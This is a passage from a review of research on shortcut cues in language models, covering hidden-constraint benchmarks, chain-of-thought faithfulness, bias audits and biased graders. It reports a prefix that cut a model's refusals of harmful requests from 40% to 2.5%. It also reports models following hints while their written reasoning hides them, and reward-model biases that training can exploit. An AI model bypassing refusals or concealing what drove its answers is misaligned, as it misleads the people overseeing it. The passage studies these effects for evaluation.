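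To test this, they trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts, written either in the usual pattern or in the pattern of a different subject area. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
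|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model answered as readily when antonyms reversed a question's meaning as when synonyms preserved it. But it almost never answered correctly when the words were random, so the sentence pattern alone was not enough, and the question about a clouded Paris is not typical of these results.

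The fall from 94% to 40% is also hard to interpret. To remove other clues, the researchers made all the sentences vague, stating only that two things were associated. For a place, the right answer might be its country or its continent, and the sentence pattern was often the best clue to which. A model that used the pattern had learned what was in its training data, and a person trained on the same data might make similar errors.

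Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on prompts from a public training collection. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. The researchers call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on the collection. Their sorting method also weakens the result. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording and as unfamiliar if it hadn't, so any model that finds some prompts confusing would do worse on the unfamiliar patterns. Judging by the percentages, each score also seems to be based on only about 15 prompts.

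In the study's most practical result, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises came before them. When synonyms replaced words in the instruction but its sentence pattern stayed the same, the model refused 35.7%. The exact words seem to have mattered far more than the pattern, so the result is weak evidence for the explanation by sentence pattern. It is still a concern because both are surface features. The study didn't include reasoning models.

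### Hidden constraints

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the right answer is ambiguous evidence too. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. To distinguish these explanations, they ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is the better answer.

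The main test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In each scenario, an obvious cue such as a short distance or low price favours an easy option, but an unstated constraint may require a more careful one. In one pair, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which changes the right answer because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best option for each version.

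Each model answers both versions seven times. Let *p*₁ be the share of careful answers when the constraint applies (the couch) and *p*₀ the share when it doesn't (the lamp). Then

selectivity = *p*₁ − *p*₀

paired accuracy = ½[*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₀)]

These are the scores that four hypothetical models would get for this pair:

| Model | Careful answers, couch | Careful answers, lamp | Accuracy on couch alone | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
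|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the constraint | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Always careful | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always takes the easy option | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Partly selective | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 86% | 0.57 | 79% |

On a test with only the couch, the first two models would get full marks, and the model that is always careful would rank above the one that is partly selective.

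The cue favours the easy option in both versions, so it points to the right answer for the lamp and the wrong one for the couch. The pair's shortcut gap is (1 − *p*₀) − *p*₁. Accuracy on the couch exceeds paired accuracy by ½[*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₀)], which is minus half the gap. A one-sided test thus overstates a model's ability when the gap is negative, that is, when the model goes against the cue too often.

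Li and colleagues ran ten models in July 2026, and all ten had negative gaps. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Paired accuracy | Shortcut gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% | −11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 92% | −9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 91% | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% | −18 |
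| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 82% | −11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 81% | −22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 71% | −20 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93% | −6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models when the constraint applies but fourth on paired accuracy. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the careful option in both versions. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the pairs.

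One of the two errors is also worse than the other. Walking to the car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip, while driving there for a gift card wastes only a little effort. Driving could therefore be a reasonable answer when a model is uncertain whether the constraint applies. The results show that the models apply constraints too widely, which is different from failing to notice them.

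The average shortcut gap over all 100 pairs is negative, but scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, are an exception. Across the ten models, accuracy on these 16 pairs was 73% when the constraint applied and 81% when it didn't, a gap of +8 points. When the constraint applied, GPT-5.4 chose the careful option in 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. By the bound, Llama followed the cue, or something correlated with it, at least 44% of the time.

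### Changing the distance

For seven open-weight models, the researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A positive value favours walking, and a value of 2.2 means the model assigns "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive". The control was a question about walking or driving to a coffee shop. If the constraint determined a model's answer, the model's preference for driving to the car wash would be the same at every distance.

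All seven models instead favoured driving steadily more as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop (the two curves had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). The constraint moved the whole curve towards driving by 2.0 to 10.1 units. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash, and it began to favour driving to the car wash only at 2 kilometres. This resembles the additive rule that Barua and colleagues found for text and images, with the constraint as one more piece of evidence.

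GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Its curve had the same shape but started lower. At 10 metres it scored only +0.9 for the coffee shop, so a modest shift from the constraint took it to −2.1. It gave the right answer because its initial preference for walking was weak. A tester can see this preference in the log-probabilities, but would need pairs such as those in CORE-100 to find it from the answers alone.

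### Prompts and graders

A prompt can also seem to improve reasoning when it only makes a model more careful. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable before answering. Its accuracy barely changed when the constraint applied, but when the constraint didn't apply, it gave the careful answer 43% of the time, up from 12%. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised its score by 9 points on the researchers' earlier benchmark, whose paired questions often differ in more than the constraint. On CORE-100, the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.04. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis gave a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.04.

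The same problem can affect grading. When GPT-5.4 was given a description of the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in scenarios where the constraint no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 sampled answers correctly.

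## Irrelevant cues in language-model decisions and grading

The short distance in the car-wash questions misled the models, but distance is normally relevant to whether to walk or drive. Other experiments vary something that shouldn't affect the answer at all, such as an applicant's name or a remark about what a professor believes. If the answers change systematically with that cue, the model is using it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can check whether the cue appears in that reasoning.

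### Hints in multiple-choice questions

In the usual experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to an authority or made the positions of the answers in a prompt's examples follow a pattern. These cues systematically changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

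*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It counted only the answers that changed to the hinted option. According to Young, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

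Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong option. One of the six hints only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. These are the results for the other five:

| Hint | Answers that changed to the hinted option | Acknowledged (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged (keywords first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 11% | 36% | 69% |
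| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 34% | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 26% | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 47% | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 54% | 79% | 88% |

The last two columns classify the same responses by different methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counts any response with a phrase such as "the professor said", and three other models vote on the rest. The difference for the professor hint suggests that the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the hint as a reason for their answer.

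Acknowledgement rates from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints in the Anthropic study and 75% in Young's study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

Some answers may also have changed for other reasons. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an uninformative extra sentence would change an answer. If it did so on 9% of questions, with three other options to change to, about 3% of all answers would switch to the hinted option by chance. The model would have no influence to acknowledge in those cases, which would be a small part of the 54% in the last row but more than a quarter of the 11% in the first.

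The acknowledgement rate also depends on whether the tester checks the reasoning traces or the final answers. By a keyword count, the hint appeared in about 88% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful (reflect how the model reached its answer) without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model consider an option it would otherwise have ignored, but the arguments it then writes might still decide the answer. A model may also mention a hint in a final check without having used it.

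*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in models' reasoning with bias in their answers to questions about social stereotypes. In five models, the correlation was below 0.6, so bias in the reasoning explained at most about a third of the variance in answer bias. Part of the mismatch may be measurement error, because other language models scored the bias in the reasoning. The reasoning still affected the answers, since inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt made all five models' answers less biased.

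### Keeping only correct answers

Some studies of faithfulness count only the questions that the model answered correctly. In October 2026, Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, showed how this changes the result. Let *C* be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the model passes the test of faithfulness. The score on correct answers is E[*AC*]/E[*C*] and the score on all answers is E[*A*], so the difference is

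E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

The two scores agree only when passing the test is uncorrelated with answering correctly.

Pan and Pan tested faithfulness on arithmetic problems in which each step uses earlier results. They changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a difference of 7.4 points, so its pass rate on the others must have been about 43%. Three other models had differences of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the true differences for the first two could be zero.

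One cause is problem difficulty, since easy problems are more likely to get through the filter and models are more likely to pass the test on them. The number of editable steps accounts for 43% of GLM-5.3's difference.

Shortcuts are another possible cause. Suppose a model follows its written reasoning on half of the problems and, independently, has a shortcut on half, and that either is enough for a correct answer. It then answers 75% of the problems correctly. Without a shortcut, it is correct only when it follows its reasoning, so keeping only the correct answers raises the share that follow the reasoning from the true 50% to 50/75, or 67%.

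Pan and Pan found no shortcut use in their main runs, and this simple model predicts differences at least six times as large as those they measured. Their test is also unusual because the language model received the edited problem as a separate question. Passing the test meant little more than solving a similar problem, so it is unsurprising that passing correlates with solving the original. The formula holds for any test of faithfulness, but the size of the effect in hint experiments is unknown.

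Every hint in Young's experiment pointed to a wrong option, so keeping only correct answers would discard all the answers that had followed a hint. Hint studies instead select the answers that changed, but the acknowledgment rate among those answers doesn't show how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68% of the hints that changed its answer, and Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 40%. But Qwen followed hints twice as often, so both models followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 14% of all hinted questions.

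### Swapped names and an automated search

Studies of hiring discrimination have long used the applicant's name as an irrelevant cue. Researchers send employers similar applications under names that suggest different sexes or ethnic groups, then compare reply rates. An employer would notice two copies of the same résumé, so these studies generally compare groups of applications. A language model has no access to an earlier query unless the tester includes it in the new one, so a tester can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the decisions pair by pair.

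The tester still has to choose which cue to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step. Their method looks for concepts that change a model's yes-or-no decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites, and it needs only black-box access:

1. Sort the inputs, such as résumés, into 10 groups of similar texts. Give a language model three from each group and ask for concepts that might affect the decision. This model doesn't see the tested model's decisions.
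2. For each concept, have a language model write two versions of an input, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it. Discard concepts whose edits change too much else.
3. Run the tested model on the original inputs, and drop any concept that its reasoning cites in more than 30% of responses.
4. Run it on both versions of 20 inputs per group, then double the sample in each round. Collect the discordant pairs, those in which the model accepts one version and rejects the other.
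5. Drop the concept if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the discordant pairs. Otherwise, apply McNemar's test to them.
6. Stop when the evidence is strong enough, when the concept has less than a 1% chance of reaching that point, or when the inputs run out.

### McNemar's test

Pairs with the same decision for both versions are not evidence of an effect in either direction. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs. If the edit has no systematic effect, each of these is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version and *c* the number in which it accepts only the second. The test statistic is

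*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a model screens 2,000 résumés, each with a woman's name and with a man's name (these counts are invented):

| | Accepted with man's name | Rejected with man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with woman's name | 1,100 | 130 |
| Rejected with woman's name | 70 | 700 |

The model accepts 61.5% of résumés with a woman's name (1,230) and 58.5% of those with a man's (1,170), a difference of 3 percentage points in favour of women. In the 200 discordant pairs, it accepts only the woman's résumé 130 times and only the man's 70 times, so *χ*² = (130 − 70)²/200 = 18. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2 times in 100,000.

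The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If we treated the two sets of decisions as separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. More discordant pairs make the test less sensitive. With 530 pairs in one direction and 470 in the other, the effect would still be 3 points, but *χ*² would be only 3.6, which would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The test therefore needs a larger effect or more inputs to detect a cue's influence on a model that decides inconsistently.

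Testing many concepts produces some significant results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of concepts, which gives 0.1% for 50 concepts. Checking the results after every round also increases the risk of false positives, so they set stricter thresholds for the early rounds. With 50 concepts, the difference has to be at least 6.6 standard errors after a quarter of the inputs, 4.7 after half, and 3.3 at the end.

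In the last step of our hypothetical example, gender would count as an unmentioned influence if it appeared in the model's reasoning for 24 of the 200 discordant pairs (12%). If it appeared for 80 of them (40%), the method would exclude gender, even though its effect on decisions would be the same.

### Hiring and loan decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés for a software job and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The table gives, in percentage points, the effects the models rarely mentioned. Ranges cover several versions of a concept, such as changing only the pronouns or only the first name. A dash can mean that the method found no effect, that it didn't test the concept, or that the model mentioned the concept too often.

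| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black applicants | Loans: women | Loans: ethnic minorities | Loans: fluent English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.7–2.8 | – | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | – |
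| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – |

All of these effects favour the group named at the top of the column. The search also found some cues that a standard check for discrimination might have missed. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, and both Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one discordant pair, where the applications differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one response and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Reading either response alone would not reveal the influence of religion, because debt is a good reason to refuse a loan. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the discordant pairs.

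In an earlier study of the same résumés, Karvonen and Marks chose gender and race as cues in advance and found effects of 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects, which they attribute to the models' step-by-step reasoning. They also call their figures lower bounds because their strict thresholds exclude borderline effects. The number of effects is a lower bound, but strict thresholds tend to exaggerate the size of the effects that pass, since a small effect passes mainly when chance has enlarged it. Only 67% of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is odd given the strict thresholds. This could be because the intervals ignore the pairing.

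The check on the reasoning can also miss real effects. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method counts this as citing the concept, so it drops the concept even if the background did affect the decision. Grok therefore has few entries in the table partly because it mentions these traits more than the other models do.

To test the whole method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise 20 concepts, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly left out all the open ones. It does not determine whether an influence is unfair, and it cannot find cues that neither a person nor the language model in the first step proposes.

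### Labels and order in grading

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, usually by asking it to choose the better of two. The intended cue is the answers' quality. A tester can keep the answers the same and change something around them.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between two answers. They gave each answer a made-up label, such as its date or its author's education, then swapped the labels. With factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first one 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For short pieces of creative writing, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Neither model's written reasons ever mentioned the date.

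The date isn't entirely irrelevant to factual answers, since an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, but it is harder to defend as a cue to the quality of a story. Two of the six models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the date in about half of their reasons for factual answers but hardly ever for creative writing, yet both had shifts of about 30 points on each type of text. Each result comes from only 100 pairs of answers.

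The order of the answers is a cleaner cue, because swapping them changes nothing else. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in both orders. A judge with no position preference would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of this, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Qwen also gave almost the same verdicts when it repeated the task, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a judge is going by quality.

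### Length and formatting

Testing for a length bias is harder because a longer answer may be more complete. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had some answers rewritten to be about 2.8 times as long without adding substance, and others reformatted with headings and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version, so a judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0.

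| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

All five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88 to 100% of pairs, so the judges that favored unpadded answers were not just choosing the shorter answer.

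Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalue formatting.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 in all 21 judges. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, although Soumik found that this model strongly preferred padded answers. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many other ways, so a judge's penalty for rambling could cancel out its preference for length. Only Soumik's edits show the effect of changing length while keeping the substance nearly the same.

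### Ignoring irrelevant changes is not enough

A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass every test described so far. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore also made small edits that should change the verdict. Their judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. For example, changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" should count against the claim, while a change of format should not.

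Three people checked whether each edit made the claim stronger. Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Verdicts changed after 44.5% of the edits that widened a claim by strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of those that made a claim more confident by removing a hedge, such as "may". The 31.9% figure probably understates how often the judges detected relevant edits, because some edits may have affected a judge's assessment without changing its verdict.

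Chen and colleagues also found that agreement with human verdicts can be misleading. A simple classifier that saw only surface features reproduced 67.4% of people's votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers. RewardBench's designers tried to remove length as a cue by making the better answer no longer than the worse one, but this reversed the cue, so always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs.

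### Reward models

Developers use a reward model to score another model's answers during training, and the second model learns to write answers that get high scores. If formatting raises the score, the second model will tend to add formatting whether or not it improves the answer.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a test set for reward models in which each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, the styles match in three, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in three. The shortcut gap is the difference in accuracy between the first and last groups.

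Some newer tests use only conflict items. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a test for judges in which only the worse answer is padded. A model that always preferred the shorter answer would score perfectly on the first test and very well on the second, just as a model that was always careful scored perfectly on the couch question.

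Developers try to train length bias away, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure towards others, and that length bias is most likely to be replaced by a bias towards agreement with the user or a confident tone. If so, a test of length alone would show an improvement even as the model relied more on another cue. Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models, although *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that this explains only about 1% of the variation in their rankings on average, and 4 to 16% for individual models.

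### Supplied answers in audio judges

Some judges receive another system's answer along with the material they grade. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether six models that judge speech relied on a recording or copied such an answer. The recordings were 240 clips of actors, each expressing one of eight emotions. The researchers added a wrong emotion, presented as a specialist classifier's output, a reference label, or both. The follow-the-cue rate is the share of verdicts that repeated the wrong emotion.

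| Judge | Correct from audio alone | Followed wrong classifier | Followed wrong reference | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 86% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 91% | 30% | 95% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 52% | 16% | 68% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 17% | 86% | 41% | 88% |

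Audio Flamingo 3 recognised emotions most accurately and followed incorrect classifier labels least often. Copying the classifier can still be reasonable, because the real classifier was right on 80% of these clips, more often than any of the judges. Under the reliability rule, a judge with this information should give the classifier most of the weight. Copying is a shortcut if the developer wants an independent opinion, because it adds nothing to the classifier's output.

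When the task was to identify the language, most judges ignored a wrong classifier. The researchers conclude that judges copy only what they can't determine from the audio. But the classifier's output came with a transcript, and five of the six judges could identify the language from the transcript with at least 96% accuracy, so they may have relied on the transcript instead of the audio. The test with a reference label is better evidence because it had no transcript. In that test, most judges gave the wrong label's language no more often than chance.

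The researchers also presented each pair of recordings in both orders and asked which recording was better. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position both times for every pair. A judge that does this is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 50% without comparing the recordings.

### Identifiers in tool output

The output of software tools can contain the answer by accident. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (October 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether a receptor on an immune cell binds to a given peptide, a short piece of protein. When the model also received the output of five biology tools, it scored 0.81, where the score is the probability that it ranks a random binding pair above a random non-binding one. A version without the tools scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, so the tools seemed to supply useful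 evidence.

The researchers first trained a simple text classifier on each tool's output. One output allowed better predictions than the others, and the useful part was a file name. The file name contained the identifier of a protein structure in a public database, and identifiers starting with certain digits were more common among binding pairs.

This showed that the shortcut was available, but not that the language model used it. The researchers therefore ran a suppression test, replacing every identifier in the input with a placeholder, and the score fell to 0.50. When they replaced the peptide sequences instead, the score stayed at 0.82, so placeholders alone probably don't confuse the model. This second result is also worrying, because receptor binding depends on the peptide, yet the model predicted equally well without its sequence.

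A check of the tools' combined output would have missed the problem. The text classifier scored at most 0.49 on all five outputs together but 0.64 on just the output containing the file name, because the irrelevant text from the other tools made the identifiers harder to detect.

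## Whether the inference holds for language models

Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers in Soumik's edited pairs but not in Norman and colleagues' ordinary ones. The step from a conflict test to everyday use needs five premises:

1. The edit changes cue A and nothing else that affects the answer.
2. Each item has one intended answer, and cue A points to a different one.
3. The model's answers come from a stable rule, and not from the wording, the order of the options or chance.
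4. The model treats the test items as it treats ordinary input.
5. A cue that wins artificial conflicts also causes errors in ordinary use.

If all five are true, a model that follows cue A in conflicts uses A as a shortcut in ordinary use.

Suppose a tester pads 200 answers without adding substance and shows a grader each padded answer beside its original. The grader chooses the padded one 72% of the time. Each premise gives a different reason to doubt that this grader rewards length in practice.

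### Changing one cue in a text

Some cues in text are easy to change alone, such as the order of two answers or the first name on a résumé. For these cues, the first premise is stronger than it is for style-transfer images, which still contain contours from the object that supplied the texture. The premise is weaker for length, tone and formality, because changing them also requires changing the words.

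Li and colleagues had this problem with their earlier benchmark of hidden constraints, where the two versions of a question differed by 10 words on average. Only 4 of the 100 pairs they audited met the standard they later set for CORE-100, which allows a difference of two words and requires 80% similarity in characters. For CORE-100, two people also compared the versions side by side and judged whether only the intended fact differed.

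They also checked whether adding any clause affects the answer. Stating that a couch is far too heavy to carry reveals the constraint but also draws attention to the couch, so a control version uses a clause of similar length about the couch's light grey cover. Irrelevant clauses changed the results by at most 2.3 percentage points. Stating the constraint helped Llama 4 Scout by 16 points more than the irrelevant clause did.

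An edit can also change what a reader infers. A follow-up test by Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers partly because of the ethnic or cultural background that Spanish implies, not only because of the extra language. One of their edited loan applications combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, a pairing unusual enough that it might affect a decision by itself. Their automatic check for side effects discarded 42% of the candidate concepts. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so some flawed edits may have passed.

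Rewriting a text twice can cancel some side effects of the rewriting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The spelling had therefore caused the whole 2-point difference, which a comparison of the original with the first rewrite would have attributed to the opening vowel.

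The same method works for length. Let *L* be the effect of length on the score and *F* the effect of everything else the rewriter fixes:

padded answer − original answer = *L* + *F*

padded answer − padded answer shortened again = *L*

This requires the rewriter to make the same kinds of fixes in both directions, and the effects of length and of the fixes to be additive. If the rewriter adds examples when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the estimate still includes the effect of the examples.

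Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. They found that length had a much smaller effect than comparisons of existing long and short answers suggested, and concluded that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Soumik's edited pairs avoid that problem, but a single rewrite can still change more than the intended feature.

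In our example, the tester has the padded answers shortened again. The grader prefers the padded answers to these new short ones only 58% of the time. That is 8 points above an even split, compared with 22 in the first result, so the other 14 points came from other changes in the rewriting.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

The second premise is weaker for text than in the depth experiments. A depth sensor can show which of two objects is closer, but there is often no comparable standard for text. The hardest case is a context-memory conflict, where a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training.

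*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of a conflict between a model's memory and a document. In the first, a model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but a real text about his life says cholera. In the second, taken from an earlier study, an invented document says that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania. A model that always follows the document is right about Tesla and wrong about France. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats memory as the better source when the document may mislead, and the document as the better source when memory may be out of date. Whether "follow the document" is a shortcut therefore depends on which documents the model will receive.

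One solution is to tell the model which source to use. Some prompts in *FutureBench* (2026) do this, and others ask the model to check whether the document is reliable before it answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured the effect of such an instruction in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Five models answered factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, after being given a one-sentence document with a false answer. The last three columns show how often they gave that false answer.

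| Model | Correct without document | Document shown with question | Document shown after model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 53% | 63% |

The figures in the last column come from 100 of the 450 questions. Jeripity Venkata's headline figures for this condition are higher, ranging from 6% to 71%, apparently because they exclude answers that matched neither source.

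When the prompt has no instruction about the document, nearly perfect agreement with it is poor evidence of a shortcut, because the person who supplied the document probably wanted the model to use it. The last column is better evidence, because there the models were told that the document may contain errors and shouldn't be used. Even so, on the third of questions with the best-known subjects, DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer 39% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 27% of the time.

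There is also no conflict unless the model knows the answer, and the first column shows that these models often didn't. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it for every variation of the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), small models almost never answered from memory when a prompt named the wrong author for a book. But most of them couldn't name the right author even without the false statement, so there was no conflict between memory and prompt.

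A good answer may also point out that the two sources disagree, rather than follow either one. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models on questions that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They then added a plausible document supporting a wrong answer and asked for a choice and a short justification. The models usually chose the document's answer, and only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Responses that flagged it were much more likely to keep the right answer.

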